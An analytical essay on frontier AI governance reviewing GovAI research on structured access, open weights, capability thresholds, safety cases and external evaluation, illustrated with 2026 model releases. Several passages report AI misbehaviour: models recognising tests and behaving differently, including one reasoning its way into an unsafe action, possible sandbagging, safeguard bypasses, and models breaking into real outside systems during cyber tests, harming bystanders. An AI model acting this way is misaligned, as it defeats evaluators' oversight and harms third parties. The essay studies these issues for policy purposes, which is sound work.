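On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations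 that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws. In Shevlane's terms this was mainly a procedural use control, since Anthropic chose the users by who they were.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

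On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different use controls, which makes them a clear example of structured access. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 omits the cybersecurity block, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for selected biologists.

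As a reproduction control, Anthropic also sends requests that look like distillation attempts to the weaker model, because a competitor could use Fable's answers to train a nearly equal model and release it without safeguards. For monitoring, the company began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. Shevlane had suggested tiers for different types of user in 2022. However, Anthropic's launch announcements do not use the term "structured access", so the match is not evidence that the company took the method from his paper.

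Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the public release came less than three months after the decision that only a handful of organisations could have such a model. The change is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that general release would depend on better safeguards. But Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were good enough, and it had an obvious commercial reason to think so.

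The published evidence for the safeguards is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic itself. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, ran for over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. Outside red teams had not found one either, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress towards one in a brief test. The safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average understates the effect on biologists, who at launch got the weaker model for most requests in their field.

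Three days after the launch, the US government set rules for access itself, as Shevlane had suggested governments could. After learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

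So the developer no longer decided alone who had access, but its users gained no influence. The power moved to one national government, which used it without notice. Anthropic later called for a durable and transparent process for government involvement, and for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. An arrangement like that would address the centralisation objection much better than the June order did.

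### The debate over open weights

GovAI's main contribution to the debate about open release came in November 2023, when *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The paper used "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's weights and architecture public, whatever the licence. Elizabeth Seger led the work from GovAI, with co-authors at the University of Cambridge, Harvard Law School, IAPS and several other institutions. Not every author endorsed every claim.

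They thought that open-sourcing most software and AI had so far brought large net benefits, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. Their concern was limited to models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks about as well as people or better, and that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

Seger and colleagues' central claim is that the analogy with open-source software breaks down. Publishing ordinary code tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for bugs and a patch usually fixes them. With a highly capable model, they expected the balance to tip towards attackers:

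- Attackers can disable the safeguards and use fine-tuning to add dangerous abilities.
- Access to the model teaches attackers about exploits they would not easily have found otherwise.
- Research into a model's flaws is slow and expensive, and the fixes are often not straightforward.
- Nobody can make users install an improved version, and a malicious user has every reason to keep the flawed one.

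They recommended that developers assess the risks before publishing a model's weights, including what the model could do after someone else fine-tuned it. They also wanted developers to consider alternatives such as staged release and structured access for researchers, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

According to Seger and colleagues, defenders of open weights mainly complain that restricted models stifle innovation, prevent outside oversight, slow the spread of AI's benefits and concentrate control in a few companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, adds some practical advantages of open weights. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the provider, adapt it to a specific task, and build on it knowing that the provider can't change or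 retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs the weights.

The events of June 2026 strengthened this case considerably. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days because of a dispute they had no part in, while anyone with a downloaded model could keep using it. A hospital or law firm that can't let a supplier keep its queries for 30 days also has a reason to avoid Mythos-class models.

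Structured access can provide some of the benefits of open weights. A developer can offer fine-tuning through its API and let approved researchers study the model's internals, as later GovAI papers discuss in detail. But structured access can't give users privacy from the provider or protect them from losing access, because the provider's ability to monitor use and withdraw the model is what makes this approach safer. For each model, a developer has to choose between keeping these controls and offering the benefits they rule out.

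Developers should probably favour openness for most models, and Seger and colleagues largely agree. The disagreement is over the few models with severely dangerous capabilities, where a lot depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. After the June order, Anthropic tried the technique from the Amazon report on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. If a freely available model can already do something harmful, restricting a stronger model does very little to prevent it.

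The same reasoning counts against publishing a model that is more dangerous than anything already available, because its release would permanently increase what every attacker can do. The best argument for publishing a model therefore depends on which model it is and when it is released, and making that argument requires the kind of risk assessment that Seger and colleagues recommended.

### When open models are three months behind

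By December 2026 the best open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until another open model narrows it.

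Other measurements put the gap at three months or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Raschka's figure leaves out unreleased models, so the gap to the best model inside a company is probably larger.

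For structured access, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous capabilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability, and the best data is on cybersecurity. In July, AISI put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave a similar figure. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated computer networks, although neither model completed the hardest network.

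Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. By this measure, anyone could download a model of similar hacking ability about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. No control that Anthropic placed on its own model could have prevented this, because modification and reproduction controls stop people from copying a model but don't stop another company from training one. The exception is blocking distillation, which could widen the gap if open-weight developers rely on closed models' answers for training, but none of these measurements shows by how much.

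Structured access can give defenders a head start, and seven months is a useful one, since Glasswing partners found their 10,000 flaws in the first two months. But a flaw stops being dangerous only when users have installed the fix, and the fix can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The head start is therefore most useful to organisations that update quickly.

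A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 strained that capacity. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described the wave in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But he also thought that overworked security teams seemed like a sign of the system working, since more people were finding and patching flaws. The wave came before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, so it is not evidence about the effect of that release.

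The small gap also changes which developer's decision matters most. Anthropic's restrictions control what people can do with the most capable system for a few months, while Moonshot's release of weights determines what anybody can do without supervision from then on. Moonshot did control access briefly. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is very little time for outsiders to find out what a model can do before its release becomes irreversible. Seger and colleagues' advice to hold some models back "at least initially" would have applied more to Moonshot's decision to release the weights than to any decision Anthropic made in 2026.

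## Testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds

A developer needs to know what a model can do to choose sensibly between restricting and publishing it. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a procedure for testing a model's capabilities and acting on the results. Google DeepMind led the work and employed ten of the 21 authors, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. Two other authors, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, were at GovAI. The rest came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, and several universities and research institutes.

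### From test results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues offer a simple rule for acting on dangerous capability evaluations. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, such as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves in unintended ways. To deploy such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended.

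That evidence is hard to get because an alignment evaluation has to support a claim about how the model behaves across a huge range of situations, whereas one success is enough to show that a model has an ability. A model might say it doesn't mind being shut down but still resist when it has a real opportunity. The paper suggests using AI to write many more tests, setting up honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and studying the model's internal workings.

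The results should affect decisions well before release. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do, then repeats the tests at intervals during the run. If a result is worrying, the developer should delay or pause training while it looks for the cause, changes the data or method, or settles for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

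Before deployment, the developer uses the results in a risk assessment that covers whether to release the model and what guardrails it needs. The developer then widens access gradually and keeps testing, because users find new applications and updates can add abilities. The paper suggests that internal use might need the same tests, particularly if a model writes code for the company's researchers.

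The paper also recommends that developers report results to regulators, outside researchers and each other. But attackers can learn from the results what is possible, and a competitor that sees it is falling behind may rush to catch up. As a compromise, the paper suggests that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems but report dangerous capabilities only when they pass a high threshold. For security, it recommends isolating risky models, requiring two people to authorise changes, and being able to cut a model off quickly. The possible threats it considers include thieves, staff and the model itself.

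Under the procedure, training should stop if results are "sufficiently concerning". The procedure does not specify how bad that is, so whoever reads the results has to decide.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, all then at GovAI, tried to fill this gap. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold instead describes an ability, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that calls for added safeguards once a model has it. The paper also discusses compute thresholds, which use the amount of training computation as a rough first filter for models that need a closer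 look.

Capability is only a proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and gave little attention to how likely that was. A company that works this way could set some thresholds too strictly. It could also accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it has no common unit for comparing them.

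Risk thresholds provide that unit, but model evaluations are much more reliable than estimates of risk. The authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk of a given type is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and use it to set the capability threshold.

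The company then relies mainly on the capability threshold when it decides whether to go ahead.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A new model raises the chance to 0.03%, so the expected number becomes 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. If the limit is 0.01 a year, the total risk was at the limit before the new model and is now three times as high.

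When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to apply the limit to the increase. Here the increase is 0.02, twice the limit, so the model fails by that measure too. They also want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The company can use the same arithmetic to set a capability threshold. An increase of 0.01 corresponds to a success chance of 0.02%, so the company should identify the level of ability that would give attackers that chance and have safeguards ready before a model reaches it. Safeguards that denied the model's help to half of the attackers would also lower the increase to 0.01.

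Whether the model passes depends on inputs that nobody knows well. With 40 attempts a year instead of 100, the increase would be 0.008 and the model would pass. If the model also raised the number of attempts from 100 to 200, expected successes would be 200 × 0.0003 = 0.06, and the increase would be five times the limit.

### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, because risk is hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents and the most important events are rare, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack.

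*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from December 2025, describes one way to make the inputs less arbitrary. The method first estimates the risk that would exist without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which have a long record, but works less well for loss of control over AI, which has no comparable baseline.

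A strict limit also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the path to harm into stages and having a different person assess each one. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so neither could easily manipulate the overall estimate. They also suggest milder consequences than an automatic ban for crossing a risk threshold, such as requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run extra evaluations.

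Other industries offer limited guidance on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The Centre's researchers consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, but encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking capabilities to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of the explicit methods for setting tolerable risk that established risk standards call for. Weak risk estimates do not excuse this, because a company that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk still accepts some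 level of risk, which outsiders cannot see and the company itself may not know.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a document in which a developer would have to defend that choice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. All five authors were at GovAI, and three of them, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, had also written the thresholds paper.

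A safety framework covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. The case also has to justify the framework. If a developer argues that its model is below every capability threshold, it must explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the way it plans. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The paper sketches what the four parts might contain:

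| Part | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed a stated buffer |
| Objective | The chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in 10 million per year |
| Argument | The model lacks the abilities that it would need to cause such an event |
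| Evidence | Evaluation results, expert consultation, a report by outside red teamers and a forecast of improvements after release |

The paper does not claim that this sketch would be adequate. Capability tests alone could hardly support a figure as small as one in 10 million, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use qualitative objectives or capability thresholds instead.

The argument in the sketch is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Inability arguments like this are the easiest kind to support, but they fail once a model crosses the threshold. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, that the model reliably won't cause it, or that other AI systems have verified the model's safety. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these alternatives.

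Some AI models already have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and the company's decision to release Claude Fable 5 to everyone depended on classifiers that block dangerous requests. Red teams have not yet found a universal way around these classifiers. That evidence is useful, but it is weaker than evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capabilities, because another attacker may still find a way around them.

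Safety cases also have critics in other industries, who say they create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. They suggest that a third party could write an opposing "risk case" to counter confirmation bias.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that work on safety cases for AI alignment rarely or insufficiently treats them as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. This would be a fair criticism of any company that wrote its safety case in the last weeks before a launch, but it is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who wanted developers to start the case early in development and update it after events such as a new jailbreak.

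### Measuring risk against competitors

Marginal risk is the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. In the illustrative calculation, the baseline was a world without the new model. The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other options: human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, since absolute risk is harder to estimate, but they are concerned about using competitors as the baseline.

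By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which had the most detailed conditions, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

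This is not an unreasonable position. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a costly safeguard may achieve very little, as the debate over open weights has already shown. But a company would need to establish three things before relying on that argument:

- The other model has really passed the capability threshold.
- Its safeguards are really weaker.
- Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

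Companies have trouble determining whether even their own models have passed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to judge, because some are confidential and others don't show in the model's behaviour.

The claim about total risk is most plausible for deliberate misuse, but even then attackers may not know about the less protected model or may struggle to switch to it. They might also combine two models with different strengths. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it. The claim is weakest for loss of control. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would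 escape would be almost 2%.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that expected attacks start at 0.01 a year and that the limit on any increase is 0.01. Five companies release models in turn, and each adds 0.008 to the risk from the models already available:

| Release | Expected successes a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before the first model |
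|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

Every company stays within the limit by its own measure, yet the risk has risen fivefold. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and the others treat that as the new baseline. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow such a race but not stop it, because every company except the least protective one could keep the promise while standards fell everywhere.

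*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially, as it would if each release increased risk by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed amount. The paper objects in particular to judging each open-weight release against the last one.

A baseline from before modern AI would keep the total increase in risk visible, but the second company in the table would then fail the test largely because of risk that the first one had created. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which type of baseline they use. Reporting both figures would be better, since a company needs to know how much risk its own release adds and a regulator needs to know the total. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management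 Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

### How testing fails

All of these methods depend on test results, which can make a model look safer than it is. One cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning, and a tester who does it badly will record a score that is too low. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance.

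*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by giving them transcripts of conversations and asking which were evaluations. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That gap is modest, and they changed only the prompts. But a tester cannot tell in advance which models a fixed set will underrate, so a score just below a threshold is poor evidence that the model's ability is below it.

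The experiment's main results suggest that tests can also fail in a different way, because the model recognises them. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The models were asked directly, so the scores do not show how often they would notice a test unprompted. On unprompted recognition, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of a model's internals that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations.

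It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress statements that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes control of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes.

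The *SayDo* figures show only a correlation, and the most obviously artificial episodes may also have been the easiest to handle safely. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

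The same paper mentions that this uncertainty has already led an outside evaluator to decline to issue an alignment assessment, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Alignment evaluations are affected most, since they are supposed to reveal how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Capability evaluations are misleading if a model deliberately underperforms, or if it uses its knowledge of the test to cheat and so looks more capable than it is. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. The test would still be recognisable, but readers would know how much to discount the results.

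Benchmarks also become saturated, when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem for inability arguments, because only a low score supports them. A perfect score on an easy test does not show whether a model is dangerous or safe. Anthropic responded reasonably to this kind of uncertainty when it chose stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

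Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that developers could tell when a model was getting close to a dangerous ability. AISI's simulated computer networks could still measure some further improvement in December 2026, since neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest one. Public benchmarks may lose their value sooner, because developers can tune their models to familiar questions. That may be why open models have looked closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

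Finally, a company can move the threshold once it knows the result. Koessler and colleagues wanted limits set in advance because a company has strong incentives to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo Schuett co-wrote, similarly proposes categories of expected harm, with the responses to each specified in advance. However, Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or the estimates seem unreliable. Both reasons are legitimate, but a company about to launch a model could easily find grounds for either.

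The best-documented changes concern the conditions for safeguards, not the capability thresholds. In September 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer's conduct only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a line in February 2025 saying that its protocols might depend on what others did. It removed the line in September, though some weaker references remained. Williams and colleagues do not show that any company made such a change so that it could release a particular model.

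Revisions can also make a framework stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers updated theirs in 2025 to cover more risks, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, so banning changes would be a mistake. A developer could make its revisions more credible by judging each model under the version in force when its testing began.

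## Arranging outside scrutiny that can be trusted

Developers run most of the tests described so far themselves, on models they want to release. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed six requirements for outsiders to check the results, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Their short workshop paper reasons mostly from other industries, but evaluators have since worked with AI companies often enough to test much of it.

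### Why developers' own reports are not enough

Customers choosing a model, campaigners and legislators all need reliable information about AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues divide this information into three kinds: what a model can do (capabilities), whether it reliably does what its developer or user intends (controllability), and how its use affects the world (impacts). They call such information "close to a necessary condition" for good governance, though far from a sufficient one. They argue that AI, like medicines and aircraft, cannot be kept safe without it.

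Governments sometimes act without good information, as the US did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic had tested whether weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But they will have trouble making good rules without it.

The next premise is that developers have reasons to misreport what they know, or to avoid finding out. The paper's example is the tobacco industry, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. The comparison is extreme, and the paper gives no case of an AI company doing the same. But the argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because honest companies also make mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show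 much about the risk anyway.

A company can also search its own records carefully and still miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for outside review therefore led the company to find the missed incident before METR had found anything itself.

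Outsiders also find new faults by running their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the usual safeguards were off. The test therefore revealed a serious fault, but bystanders bore some of the consequences. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

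Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny could be worse than useless, because it could create a false sense of security. METR's reviews show how this might happen even when reviewers are careful. In the May review, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed will overestimate how strong METR thought the report's evidence was.

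Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to any certificate that declares a model safe, but a much weaker one to letting outsiders look for faults and publish what they find, since a fault is informative even if no test can prove there are no others.

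### What the requirements demand

Anderljung and colleagues want scrutineers to be able to fine-tune a model as well as use it, and to study versions without safety training, related models, and data on its effects from sources other than the developer. They recommend that policymakers require developers to give secure access to vetted outsiders. Outsiders with limited access have to rely on what the developer tells them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives a mild example from the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR became more confident that its results were not misleading partly because of OpenAI's own answers to a checklist of questions.

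A searching attitude means trying to discover problems that nobody has listed yet. Volkswagen designed its cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a fixed set of AI tests invites the same trick. An AI model might even do this without its developer intending it, since models can often recognise tests. Scrutiny without this attitude produces a list of passed benchmarks and no surprises. The authors compare good scrutineers to scientists rather than auditors and suggest three ways to encourage them:

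- legal protection for people who test models in good faith
- competition between several teams, with rewards for exposing flaws
- standards that say what to look for but leave the method open

Proportionality means that riskier models get more scrutiny. Risk depends on a model's capabilities, how new its design is, how many people it will affect and what they will use it for. A regulator can't know the capabilities before anyone has tested them, so it would have to predict them from earlier models and adjust as results come in. Anderljung and colleagues suggest classes of risk similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

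Their example is aviation, where a change to an existing aircraft gets less scrutiny than a new design. Copying this approach is riskier than they suggest. The Boeing 737 MAX, which they cite elsewhere as a failure of certification, was itself an update of a 1960s aircraft. An AI developer could present a much more capable model as a minor new version, so the amount of testing should depend on what has changed rather than what the company calls it.

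The resources scrutineers need are time, money and computing power. As a warning about time, the paper cites the 737 MAX, two of which crashed partly because certification was rushed to keep up with competitive delivery schedules. Scrutineers also need pay that attracts leading experts and enough credit to run many queries. When resources are short, the final report often shows gaps in what was tested.

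No single team knows enough to assess a general-purpose model. Judging whether a model helps with biological weapons takes people who understand pathogens and weapons control, and a few governments may employ most of them. The paper recommends public funding to train evaluators outside the companies, and government help where national security is involved. Outsiders have trouble spotting a lack of expertise because they would have to notice the questions that evaluators never thought to ask. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

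The energy company Enron collapsed after its auditors failed to uncover and report fraud. Several of these requirements were missing. The auditors were not independent of management, had reasons not to criticise it and worked to formulaic standards, while the committee overseeing them lacked expertise and resources. The paper does not list lack of access as a cause, so auditors can evidently see a company's books and still miss or ignore what is in them.

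### Four decisions a developer should share

People often treat an evaluator's independence as a question of money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anderljung and colleagues, building on earlier work by Deborah Raji and others, are more concerned with who controls the scrutiny, and want developers to give up some control over four decisions.

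A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewers can pick friendly ones and make others worry about being hired again. Philanthropic funding can make evaluators less dependent on developers for pay. METR, for example, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer to invite it. A regulator or an independent body could choose the evaluator instead, possibly from a list of accredited evaluators.

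A developer could also weaken a review by controlling its scope and methods. It could exclude an awkward question, or have the reviewer check only an argument that the developer wrote. The reviewer can then point out errors in that argument but may never learn about a risk it left out. A better contract would let the reviewer add questions.

Whoever controls access can in practice veto an evaluation, because evaluators can test only what they can reach. Promises of access offer little protection. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators employee-level access, but no one could make OpenAI keep the pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

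The last decision is how to handle the results. If a company can stop an evaluator from telling regulators or the public about a danger, the finding may change nothing. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a report could help attackers or competitors. The authors want standard contracts and limits on non-disclosure agreements, so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate alone with a much larger company. They also want someone to hold evaluators accountable, for example over conflicts of interest.

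### Where the requirements conflict

The people who understand frontier models best tend to have worked with their developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR lacks the independence the law requires of an accountant, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

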